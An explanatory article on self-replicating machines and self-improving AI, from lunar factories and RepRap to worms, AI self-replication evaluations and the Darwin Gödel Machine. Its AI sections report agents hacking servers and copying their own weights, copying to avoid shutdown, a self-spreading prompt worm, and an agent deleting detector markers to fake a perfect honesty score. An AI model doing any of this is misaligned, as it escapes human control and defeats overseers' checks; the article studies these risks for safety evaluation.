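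Maker-replicators and evo-replicators raise different concerns. A maker-replicator could multiply and manufacture without evolving if it copied its description perfectly and rejected altered ones. An evo-replicator might make nothing useful, but selection would still favour the variants that left the most copies, regardless of what its designers wanted.

### Closure

Every self-replicating machine depends on things outside itself, which can include energy, tools, ready-made parts and information. The computer pioneer Konrad Zuse called these things the machine's *Rahmen*, or frame. In *More Recent Developments*, Taylor and Dorin describe his view that a machine with a simpler frame is more autonomous. Zuse began building an assembly machine as a first step, but abandoned it in 1974.

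Closure is the share of its own parts, materials and information that a self-replicating machine can supply without outside help. Suppose a machine weighs 1,000 kilograms and makes 95% of its own mass. Every copy then needs 50 kilograms of imported parts, so

new machines per month ≤ imports per month / (imported share × mass of one machine)

At 95% closure, imports of 500 kilograms a month are enough for only 10 new machines a month. If there is one machine at the start and each machine can build one copy a month, the number doubles each month, reaching 16 after four months, and then rises by only 10 a month. If unused imports from the early months are not stored, there are 96 machines after a year, compared with 4,096 at full closure. Raising closure to 99% lifts the limit to 50 new machines a month, but imports still limit growth.

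Measuring closure by mass can be misleading. A robot that makes everything except its computer chips may have a closure above 99% by mass, but it can't build a working copy without chips. Chips are among the hardest parts to make, because chip factories need extremely pure materials and precise equipment. One way around this is to use simpler electronics. Freitas and Merkle describe a plan by Gregory Chirikjian's group for lunar robots controlled by relays and vacuum tubes, which are bulky but much easier to make from materials on the Moon.

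A group of machines can achieve closure even when none of its members could alone. Gitik therefore applies the definition to sets of machines and looks for the best seed, a subset that can build the rest. Suppose an excavator, a furnace and an assembler can together build one another. If the furnace and assembler can build an excavator from surface soil, a mission would need to carry only those two.

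### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980 a NASA study group designed a factory that would grow on the Moon. It would start from a seed of about 100 tonnes, with robots to mine the soil, extract materials, make parts and assemble machines. *Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982), the published study, says later factories need not be exact copies, because people on Earth could redesign them remotely.

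The study group cited estimates that space factories could achieve 90 to 96% closure. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", which are light but hard to make, such as chips and precision instruments. These estimates were for factories that make other products rather than copies of themselves, so they are weak evidence for a factory that has to reproduce all its own equipment. Nobody has built the proposed maker-replicator, and its design relies on people for the first seed, the vitamin parts and at least some of the control.

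### Blocks and cubes

The first physical replicators were much simpler. In the 1950s the geneticist Lionel Penrose made wooden blocks that could hook together when he shook them in a tray. Loose blocks did not join on their own, but if he added a hooked pair, neighbouring blocks tilted and hooked together in the same way. The pair provided only the pattern to copy, since Penrose supplied all the blocks and the energy by shaking the tray.

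In 2005, Victor Zykov, Hod Lipson and two colleagues at Cornell University built a self-copying robot out of motorized cubes about 10 centimetres across. Each cube has two halves that swivel against each other and electromagnets on its faces that grip other cubes. A tower of four cubes bent over, picked up more cubes from fixed places and stacked them into a second tower, which helped to complete itself. The process took about two and a half minutes.

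The tower moved and assembled the cubes, using power from the table. People supplied the finished cubes, each already containing its motor, its electronics and the whole program, and placed them where the tower's program required. The copy is real and can make another, but nearly all of its complexity was already in the parts. Von Neumann had warned that a designer who chooses parts that are too large and capable leaves no problem to solve.

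### RepRap

RepRap, which Adrian Bowyer started at the University of Bath in 2005, is a 3D printer designed to print as many of its own parts as possible. By 2008, one had printed parts for a second working machine. A RepRap could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. People bought the motors, electronics and metal rods, loaded the plastic, and assembled everything by hand.

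The printer makes only about half of its own parts, so the number of printers can grow only as fast as people buy the other components and find time to assemble them. Many people built one because the printer also makes useful things. Bowyer compared the relationship between people and printers to that between insects and flowers, in which each benefits from the other. The design files were public and people improved them, so later printers differed from the first.

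### Xenobots

In 2021 Sam Kriegman, Douglas Blackiston and colleagues reported that xenobots, small clumps of living frog cells, could replicate. Each clump has about 3,000 cells and swims with the hair-like cilia on its surface. In a dish of loose stem cells, the moving clumps pushed cells into piles, and piles of about 50 or more cells could develop into new swimming clumps within five days.

Round clumps usually produced only one further generation, and never more than two. An evolutionary search in simulation found a better shape, which looked like an open mouth. Clumps that researchers cut into this shape gathered larger piles and produced up to four generations. But the piles rounded off as they grew, so the offspring did not inherit the improved shape.

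The parents only pushed the cells together. People provided tens of thousands of fresh cells for each round, and the cells already had their own metabolism and the ability to form tissue. *Self Replicating Machines on the Moon* rejects the prediction that artificial cells will lead to self-replicating robots before mechanical replicators appear. The frog experiment doesn't settle that dispute, because it used natural cells.

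### Breeding robots

Other researchers have focused on evolution and left the copying to a separate machine. In 2000, Lipson and Jordan Pollack evolved robot designs in a simulation and had a 3D printer make the bodies, but people still fitted the motors.

Luzius Brodbeck, Simon Hauser and Fumiya Iida automated more of the work in 2015. Their "mother robot" was an industrial arm that glued together one to five cubes, some of them motorized, to make a small crawling robot. A camera measured how far each robot moved. A computer stored each robot's construction steps and motor settings, changed or combined those of the better robots, and sent the new instructions to the arm. In each of five experiments, the arm built ten generations of ten robots. The fastest robots in the last generation were about twice as fast as the fastest in the first.

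The child robots could not build anything, and the mother robot never built another mother robot. People supplied the arm, the cubes, the glue and the measure of success. The doubling in speed is good evidence that selection can improve robots' physical bodies without a simulation, but only within the limits of what a few cubes can do.

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, run by British and Dutch universities, allowed more varied bodies. A printer made a plastic skeleton, and a robot arm fitted ready-made "organs" such as wheels, sensors and a computer. A body that combines features of two parents may not suit either parent's controller, so each new robot had time to learn before the system evaluated it. In *More Recent Developments*, Taylor and Dorin list both projects among those that still involve people in the process.

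### Robots that absorb parts

In 2025 Philippe Wyder, Lipson and colleagues at Columbia University presented robots that grow by taking in parts from their surroundings or from other robots, a process they called "robot metabolism". The basic module is a bar that can lengthen and shorten, with magnets at both ends. Bars joined into flat shapes and then into a four-sided pyramid. One pyramid picked up an extra bar, used it like a walking stick and moved downhill about two thirds faster.

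The robots moved and did some of the joining, and people supplied complete bars containing motors, batteries and electronics. This is closer to growth and repair than to copying. Reusing old parts could still help with replication by reducing the number of new ones a robot needs, but it doesn't increase the total number of bars.

### Which definition each one meets

| System | Makes a working copy of itself | Changes can pass to later generations | Makes other things |
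|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar factory | Planned, with imports | Through redesign on Earth | Planned |
| Cornell cubes | Yes, from finished cubes | No | No |
| RepRap | Partly: prints about half the parts, and people assemble them | Yes, through its design files | Yes |
| Xenobots | Roughly, for up to four generations | Not shown | No |
| Mother robot | No | Yes, in the children's designs | Yes, small crawling robots |
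| Autonomous Robot Evolution | No | Yes, in the robots' designs | Yes, robots with printed bodies |
| Columbia's robots | No, they grow | No | No |

The Cornell cubes and the xenobots count as standard-replicators if one allows them such a generous supply of parts. RepRap comes closest to being a maker-replicator. The two breeding projects produce evolution without self-replication, because the machine that does the building does not itself change.

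No existing machine meets Doubrovinski's test. A change to the program in one Cornell cube would not reach the next tower, because people have already installed the program in the new cubes. RepRap seems to come closer, since a change to its files reaches later printers and a bent rod does not. But ordinary computers copy those files, and would continue to do so if every printer disappeared. The same is true of the designs in the breeding experiments. Computers can easily copy a description, but the machines still depend on people for most of the construction. A program that runs on a computer is easier to copy because the copy needs only existing storage and processing time.

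## Programs that copy themselves across networks

A computer can copy a program in moments, but the copy does nothing until a computer runs it. To spread across a network, a program needs access to another computer, enough memory and processing power there to run, and some way to keep running once people notice it.

### The reproduction number

The reproduction number, *R*, is the average number of new copies each existing copy produces. Epidemiologists use the same measure for diseases. If a program starts as one copy, the *n*th generation after it contains *R*<sup>*n*</sup> copies on average.

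Suppose that *R* is 0.9. The next generations average 0.9, 0.81 and 0.73 copies, and so on, and the total including the original is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

If *R* is 1.1, the sum grows without limit. The tenth generation averages 2.6 copies, the fiftieth 117, and the hundredth about 13,800. If a generation takes an hour, the hundredth arrives after a little over four days.

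These figures are averages, and a single copy can fail by chance. If the number of new copies each copy makes follows a Poisson distribution, as epidemiologists often assume for infections, a line that starts from one copy with *R* at 1.1 dies out about 82% of the time. With ten independent starting copies, all ten lines die out about 14% of the time.

Growth also stops eventually, because infections and repairs leave fewer machines to infect. Once a tenth of the vulnerable machines are infected or repaired, a tenth of the attempts to infect them are wasted. *R* then drops from 1.1 to 0.99, and the outbreak starts to shrink.

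It helps to split *R* into two parts:

*R* = attempts each copy makes × share of attempts that succeed

A copy that makes 20 attempts and succeeds in 5% of them has an *R* of 1. A low success rate is therefore reassuring only if each copy makes few attempts. Defenders can lower the success rate by fixing the flaws the program exploits, or lower the number of attempts by finding copies sooner.

### The Morris worm

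*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run independently and spread a fully working version of itself to other machines. A virus can't run by itself. Researchers at Xerox reported in 1982 on worms they had built to do useful work on several computers at once.

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a worm began to spread across the internet, which then connected just over 60,000 computers. The *New York Times* soon named its author as Robert T. Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, and a court later convicted him. The worm could infect only two families of computer running certain versions of the Unix operating system, but within about seven hours it had reached universities from Massachusetts to California.

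Estimates of the worm's reach differ. Spafford puts it at less than 5% of the machines on the internet, or fewer than about 3,000. eWeek's *Who Let The Worms Out?* (2001) gives 10%, or about 6,000. Spafford's figure is probably more reliable, because he helped to fight the worm and wrote soon afterwards.

The worm, which contained no code to destroy data, did its damage by using up processing time, mostly because many copies ended up on the same machine. When two copies met, one was supposed to shut down, but it did so only after a long delay. One copy in seven never checked for others, so if a machine caught the worm 70 times, about ten copies would keep running whatever the others did. On one machine at the University of Utah, a standard measure of how many processes are waiting to run reached 100, when under 10 was normal for such machines at quiet times.

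The worm had no mechanism to stop its spread, so people had to clean and repair the machines. A group at Berkeley published interim steps to halt it less than 12 hours after its discovery. The worm could not infect machines that lacked the flaws it exploited. Computers at the University of Pennsylvania, none of which was susceptible, recorded 210 infection attempts in 12 hours.

A friend of Morris's posted an anonymous warning, with brief advice on stopping the worm, at 3:34 on the first morning, but computers and networks were so overloaded that it took well over 24 hours to get through. Some sites had disconnected themselves for protection, which also kept out the repairs. *The Helminthiasis of the Internet* (Reynolds, 1989) reports that the worm was gone from most computers within 48 to 72 hours, though Spafford notes that infection attempts continued into early December.

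Later worms left less time to respond. In March 2004 one called Witty infected about 12,000 computers within half an hour.

### The Fudan experiments

An AI model is harder to copy than an ordinary worm because there is more to move and set up. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication for an AI agent as deploying a complete, working replica of itself on other machines without human supervision. The replica includes the model's weights, the agent's code and the software needed to run them.

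In December 2024, a group at Fudan University in Shanghai claimed that AI systems could already copy themselves. Their paper, *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2024), uses "red line" to mean a danger point that AI systems should never cross. The group tested systems built on two openly available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B. They reported that the systems could also copy themselves to avoid being shut down, and could make a chain of copies. They warned that, in the worst case, AI systems would take over more computers, form a species and collude against people.

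The group's second paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), claims to be the first to test self-replication from start to finish. Earlier evaluators had tested skills separately and concluded that AI systems could not yet copy themselves. Testing the whole task is an advantage because a model may pass every part separately and still fail to combine them.

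The main objection to the experiments is that they left out the problem of gaining access. Air, Volkov and colleagues point out in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) that the Fudan agents had direct access to the target from the start. One model with 32 billion weights succeeded 70% of the time under these conditions. Anyone may download these models, and a competent technician with the same access could install a copy using ordinary commands. The results are good evidence that AI agents could do this technician's job by early 2025, but weak evidence for an uncontrolled population of AI systems, which would have to find and keep computers that nobody had given them.

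### RepliBench

In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, published a set of tests called RepliBench. The tests cover the separate skills a model would need to obtain computing power and money, get hold of its own weights, install itself elsewhere and stay there. Some tasks involve buying computer time from a cloud provider or passing the identity checks that financial services require.

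Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A task counted as passed if any of ten tries succeeded. If the tries were independent, a model that succeeded on 7% of them would pass about half the tasks. This scoring is a sensible way to find out whether a model has a skill at all, but it makes the skill look more reliable than it is.

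The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 tests over time. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The institute still judged models "currently unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". The tests are simplified, and a real attempt would have to complete several steps without anyone noticing. If a model had a 60% chance of completing each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time, even if nobody was looking for it. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing themselves and keeping their access.

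A model that can copy itself may also not try to. The institute had seen no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously. But according to Air and colleagues, a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues found that over half of the models it tested did try when they had access to a computer cluster and were under operational pressure. Such pressure can be ordinary. In one scenario in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the agent has to keep a service running under changing demand, and extra copies of itself would help. In another, an automated process regularly shuts down services to free up resources. The two findings are compatible if models try to copy themselves only when it helps with a task.

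### Breaking in and copying in one test

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, added the step the Fudan experiments left out. Their agents had to break into a deliberately vulnerable server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and start the copy running. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests. The table leaves out runs in which the model refused the task.

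| Model | Runs | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 36 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 37 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 35 | 29 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 30 | 9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 28 | 16 |

All three Claude models could break into this server almost every time, and the improvement came in what they did after breaking in. This fits the AI Security Institute's finding that models in 2025 were weak at installing themselves, and suggests that models quickly got better at it. OpenAI's models improved too, from no working copies with GPT-5 to 12 in 36 runs with GPT-5.4.

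But the Claude and GPT agents copied Qwen's weights instead of their own, which stay on their developers' computers, out of the agents' reach. Only the Qwen models, whose weights are public, reproduced themselves in the full sense. The Qwen models also refused fairly often. Qwen3.5-122B declined 77 of its 124 runs, and counting those refusals as failures lowers its success rate from 19% to 7%. But Air and colleagues found the refusals inconsistent and point out that further training can remove them from a model with public weights.

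The team then tested whether a copy could make another copy. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single instruction on a machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the copy in Finland made one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened. This shows that such a chain is possible, but not how often one would succeed. If each step succeeded 33% of the time, as this model did on the first test server, all three steps would succeed about 4% of the time.

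The chain also can't show a growing outbreak, because each copy had only one target and *R* therefore could not exceed 1, whatever the success rate. At a success rate of 33%, *R* would be 0.33, and one original would lead to an average of 1.5 copies in total, including the original. For an outbreak to grow, each copy would need more targets. The experiment supplied every target's address, but Air and colleagues think that finding suitable machines is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory.

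Suitable machines are scarce because the model is large. Qwen3.5-122B takes up about 119 gigabytes, which takes about 16 minutes to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Running it requires two powerful graphics processors, which together cost $5 to $8 an hour to rent. A copy that paid for its own processors would need at least $120 a day. On a stolen machine, the owner pays but may notice that an expensive processor is busy. Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single processor for $1 to $2 an hour, so smaller models could make many more machines suitable.

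Copies may have many chances to replicate before anyone detects them. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of 10 days for organizations to detect an intrusion. A copy that made one attempt an hour for 10 days would make 240 attempts, and one success would be enough to keep *R* at 1. Nobody has measured the success rate against ordinary servers. The test servers each had one simple flaw, none of the usual defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. Agents can break into real systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July 2026, but a break-in alone doesn't give a model somewhere to run for long.

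### Copies that change, and messages that spread

A program that only makes exact copies of itself cannot evolve. In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested ways for a language model to have offspring that differ from it. In one, the model copies its own weights with small random changes. In another, it writes text that its offspring trains on, much like the distillation described earlier. Small models could reproduce and evolve, and selection improved them and fitted them to narrow tasks.

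Selection also lowered the rate of random change. Most random changes to a working model are harmful, so a line that makes fewer of them tends to leave more successful offspring. Unlike a living thing, a language model can reduce this rate to zero, and Hintze suggests that this may limit its evolution. The largest models could write programs that reproduce in these ways, but it is still technically and economically infeasible for them to reproduce by teaching offspring. For now, a large model would most likely spread as identical copies, which defenders would find easier to recognize than a population that kept changing.

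A worm can also use AI models without copying one. Air and colleagues report that in 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated a piece of text that spreads between applications built on language models by getting each model that reads it to pass it on. It needs no 119-gigabyte transfer or spare graphics processor, because the receiving application already has a model running. This largely removes the main limit on self-copying models, although the text can do only what each application permits.

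### Robots that could infect other robots

Robots contain computers and many have wireless connections, so a worm can spread between them too. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a flaw in robots made by the Chinese company Unitree. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), it affected the four-legged Go2 and B2 and the humanoid G1 and H1. The flaw was in the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect a robot to Wi-Fi, and it let a nearby attacker take complete control of the robot. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in a public database of security flaws, rates the flaw's severity as high, at 7.3 out of 10.

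Makris and Finisterre said the flaw would let an infected robot search for other Unitree robots within Bluetooth range and take them over automatically. They did not report an outbreak. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* notes that any real spread would depend on how owners had set up their robots and whether they had installed fixes.

Unitree acknowledged the problem on 29 September and said that most of the fixes were complete and would reach users soon, according to Particle News' *Researchers expose UniPwn flaws letting hackers seize Unitree robots and spread infections*. Particle News is a news aggregator, so this is weaker evidence than a statement from the company, and the article doesn't establish how many owners installed the fixes. A fix sent over the internet can reach robots much faster than an infection can spread over Bluetooth, if the robots accept only updates the maker has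 signed.

The closest thing to observed spread came from a test of other flaws, found later in the G1. Security Affairs' *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* reports that the researcher Laflamme tried the technique on only two robots in the same room, and that its wider reach is unclear. There appears to be no public report of an infection passing between Unitree robots outside a test, though an owner might not notice one or might not report it.

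Bluetooth's short range would make a large outbreak difficult. A robot alone in a house has no neighbours to infect, so its *R* is zero. In a laboratory with five vulnerable robots, one could infect the other four, but the infection would then stop unless someone moved a robot to another site. If each infected site infected 0.2 others on average, the outbreak would reach an average of 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 sites, or about six robots. A warehouse with hundreds of the same model would be much more exposed, as would a rental company that moved its robots between customers.

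Even in a small outbreak, an infected robot could replace all of its neighbour's software, which would give it far more power over that neighbour than Bashful had over Happy. As with a computer virus, though, a person would have written the program that the infected robot passed on.

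## Machines that improve themselves

Self-improvement requires a change that makes a machine, or its successor, do better on some measure, so making exact copies of a program does not count. The term covers several different processes, and writers often cite evidence for one as if it were evidence for another.

### Four kinds of self-improvement

In the simplest kind of self-improvement, a machine learns by adjusting its parameters while its program stays the same. Happy's 45 probabilities changed this way, as a neural network's weights do during training.

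A program can also rewrite its own code, which allows changes that learning can't make. Happy couldn't give itself a tenth action, but a program with access to its own files could add one.

A machine may instead design a better successor without changing itself. This is self-improvement only in a loose sense, because the better machine is a different one.

Finally, a machine can get better at improving itself, so that later improvements are larger or come sooner. Happy could have done this by changing the size of its own learning step. With a step of three tenths instead of a fifth, it would have settled on an action after seven successes in a row rather than ten.

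The Reading robots only adjusted parameters. Sharing experience made larger steps workable, but people still chose the step size.

People use the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses it for everything from AI that helps people a little with AI research to AI that does all of it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that some definitions would cover almost any technology, while others require full automation. So a company can truthfully announce that recursive self-improvement has begun when very little has changed.

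### Good's argument

The best-known argument about such machines comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on codebreaking with Alan Turing. In a few sentences, Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, argued roughly as follows:

1. Suppose people build an ultraintelligent machine, one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person.
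2. Designing machines is one of these activities.
3. The machine could therefore design an even better machine.
4. The better machine could do the same, and so on, so there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first such machine within the twentieth century, according to Boys Who Cried AI, an anonymous website that collects failed forecasts. He was wrong about the date, but that doesn't affect the rest of his argument.

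The second step is true but incomplete, because designing an AI system also takes experiments, and even a clever designer needs computers to run them. The third step follows if people designed the first machine by themselves and a better machine is possible. The machine is a better designer than they are, so it should be able to improve on their work.

The fourth step is the weak one, because even if every machine is better than the last, the improvements might get smaller and the series might level off. Cunningham and colleagues make this objection to Good, saying that an explosion may not follow if new ideas become harder to find or if the process runs short of something it needs.

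Good also assumed more than his argument requires, because a machine that was excellent at designing AI and poor at everything else could still start the series.

According to a later book on the reading site Bookmate, he wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

### Changing only after a proof

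Good didn't say how a machine would find its improvements, but Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a method in 2003. His *Gödel Machines* describes a program that may rewrite any part of its own code, but only once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. He named the program after Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 work used formulas that refer to themselves.

The program starts with axioms, statements it may take as given, which describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows of its surroundings, and a utility function that scores outcomes. Schmidhuber's overview of AI history, *2006* (2007), explains that a proof searcher then works through pairs of possible proofs and programs. When it finds a valid proof that running the paired program would raise the utility, it runs that program, which rewrites the original program's code.

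Suppose the utility is the number of jobs finished by midnight, and a rewrite would take 60 seconds to install and save 2 seconds on every later job. The rewrite is worth installing with 100 jobs to go, because it saves 200 seconds, but not with 20 to go, because it saves only 40. The proof also has to show that rewriting now is better than searching longer for another rewrite. This is why Schmidhuber calls each rewrite globally optimal rather than just an improvement on the present code.

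*New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, another of his papers, claims that if no provably useful rewrite exists, people won't find one either. That is true only of improvements that someone can prove useful in advance. Engineers find most improvements by trying them, and for a modern AI system there is rarely any other way. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a coding agent that gets an extra tool for running tests. The tool might help or confuse the model, depending on how developers trained it, and there is no known way to prove which.

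### Trusting a successor of equal strength

In 2013, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a deeper problem with relying on proof that arises when the new version will itself act on proofs.

Take a machine that acts only after proving, from a set of axioms T, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that follows the same rule with the same axioms. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because the successor will prove things that the first machine hasn't had time to work out. It needs a general guarantee that whatever the successor proves safe really is safe. In other words, for every statement S about safety, it has to prove from T:

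if T proves S, then S is true

A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If T includes ordinary arithmetic, it can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. To give the general guarantee, the machine would therefore have to prove every possible action safe, including the dangerous ones. It could do that only if its axioms were contradictory, because anything follows from a contradiction.

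The machine can approve a successor with weaker axioms, since a stronger system can often show that a weaker one is reliable. But the successor has the same problem, so it can approve only a still weaker system. With ten systems, each able to approve only the one below it, the line ends after nine successors.

A machine that accepts strong evidence instead of proof avoids the problem posed by the theorem, but its risk of error grows with each rewrite. If each of 100 rewrites has an independent 1% chance of doing serious harm, the chance that none does is 37%. The theorem also isn't a problem when a machine can work out exactly what the new code will do, as with a faster way to sort a list.

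### How gains add up

Whether improvements level off or run away depends on how each gain compares with the last. Suppose that each round's gain is *r* times the gain of the round before. If the first gain is 10% of the machine's starting performance and *r* is 0.5, the gains are 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and so on, and they add up to

10% / (1 − 0.5) = 20%

The machine improves in every round forever but never gets more than 20% better than it was at the start. If each gain is instead a percentage of the performance just before it, the limit is about 21%. The same sum gives the size of an outbreak when the reproduction number is below one.

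| *r* | Total gain after 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 65% | 99% | 100% |
| 1 | 100% | 500% | None |
| 1.1 | 159% | about 11,600% | None |

In practice *r* would change along the way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists computing power, energy, data, experiments, human decisions and diminishing returns among the things that could limit the process.

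Speed alone doesn't reveal *r*. A machine with a first gain of 50% and an *r* of 0.5 almost doubles its performance within a few rounds and then stalls. One with a first gain of 1% and an *r* of 1.1 needs 26 rounds to double, but keeps improving. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a fuller model and also concludes that progress can be rapid without being self-sustaining, and that it can become self-sustaining before anyone notices an acceleration. The model also shows that an industry can pass the threshold even if no single company does. For example, if each of two companies gains 0.6 times its own last improvement plus 0.6 times the other's, the combined *r* is 1.2.

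The table counts rounds rather than months, but Ord argues that the length of a round, which he calls the generation time, matters more than most models allow. If the first round takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many rounds fit into 24 months. Even a fixed gain of 10 percentage points a round would then add up to infinity by the end of those 24 months. But if every round takes at least a month, because training and testing a model takes that long, the total stays finite at any given date. Growth may still be very fast, and Ord identifies patterns of growth that are faster than exponential but never reach infinity in a finite time. He doubts that anyone in the field expects real capabilities to become infinite, so the question is how far they would rise before the model stopped fitting.

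### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues kept the idea of a program that rewrites its own code, but replaced proof with testing. Their Darwin Gödel Machine starts with one coding agent, which has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and editing files. In each round the software picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. A model proposes a new feature based on the agent's logs from earlier tests, and the agent writes the feature into a copy of its own code. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores below its parent, because one of its descendants may perform very well.

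After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the problems on SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs, compared with 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes included better editing tools and a step in which the agent reviews its own proposed solutions.

The team also ran a version in which the original agent made all the modifications, and it did worse than the full system. This comparison is more informative than the scores because it suggests that the later agents were better at improving agents as well as at fixing software.

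The agents used the same language model throughout (Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench), and they couldn't change how the software chose parents or kept the archive. The best of the 80 agents also owes some of its score to luck. If the score came from 200 problems, chance could account for a few percentage points, but not 30. OpenAI later audited SWE-bench and reported that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the harder ones had faulty tests. These flaws make the 50% score less meaningful, but they explain little of the rise, because the first and last agents used the same model.

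In a side experiment, the researchers set the system to reduce how often its agents falsely claimed to have run tests. Their detector relied on markers that the agent's code printed whenever it used a tool. One agent was told to leave the markers alone but removed them, and it got a perfect score because the detector had nothing left to check. The researchers found out because the archive kept a record of every change. The wheeled robot that earned points by spinning on the spot had only exploited a badly chosen reward, whereas this agent could edit part of the system that measured its success.

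### AlphaEvolve and later systems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves other programs rather than its own code. Language models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting point for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method known until then, which dated from 1969.

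Google also used AlphaEvolve on the software that trains Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Google reports that this made one important calculation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. This is a real loop, in which a model speeds up the training of its successor, but a very weak one. The calculation can have taken up only about 5% of the training time, so even eliminating it would have saved no more than that.

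Several newer systems build on the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents (2026) can also edit the procedure that produces their modifications, which the earlier system could not do. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants perform. An agent that scores 35% but whose offspring average 45% would be a better parent than one that scores 40% but whose offspring average 38%. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience while they evolve, as the Reading robots did while they learned.

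All these systems need an automatic test that scores each version quickly, so they work best on coding and calculation. Model-written programs for real robots are harder to improve in this way, because someone has to reset the scene and the checks are often wrong.

### AI research inside the companies

The companies that develop the most advanced models have the most direct evidence on whether AI speeds up AI research. Most of it is self-reported, and outsiders can't check it.

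GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of a paper from September 2026, gives Anthropic's main figure. In August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. Anthropic calls this the share of the work that Claude "leads", and notes that its own models made the ratings. The figure would be too high if those models overrate the work of similar models.

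Anthropic has also reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress, which is compatible with the other finding. If 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the whole would take 74% as long, and progress would be about 1.35 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require eliminating half of the working time. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports an example at the company, where Claude writes code so quickly that the people who review it have become the bottleneck. The 26% may also include work that nobody would have bothered to do by hand, in which case the time saved is even less.

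Cunningham and colleagues collect several other figures. Anthropic's researchers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, which the paper describes as very likely an overestimate. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, an April 2026 model did better than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, though this measures how much its researchers used the models rather than how much more they discovered.

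Evidence from outside these companies suggests smaller gains. In a survey by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, technical workers estimated their gain at 1.4 to 2 times, though they too were judging their own productivity. An earlier METR trial measured working time directly and found that AI tools from early 2025 slowed experienced programmers down. Models have improved a great deal since then, so the trial is weak evidence about 2026, but it is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own productivity.

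Companies also have money at stake in these claims. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that the company Recursive Superintelligence has raised hundreds of millions of dollars to pursue self-improving AI.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom work at METR, try to estimate something close to *r*. They follow one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests of AI models, around the loop:

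return on research × extra research effort per point × points gained from more efficient methods > 1

If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without extra people or computing power from outside. The paper puts the first term at 1 because the efficiency of AI methods and research resources have both roughly tripled each year. It puts the last term at 6.5, based on the past relationship between computing power and scores. Acceleration therefore requires each point to add more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15%, to research effort.

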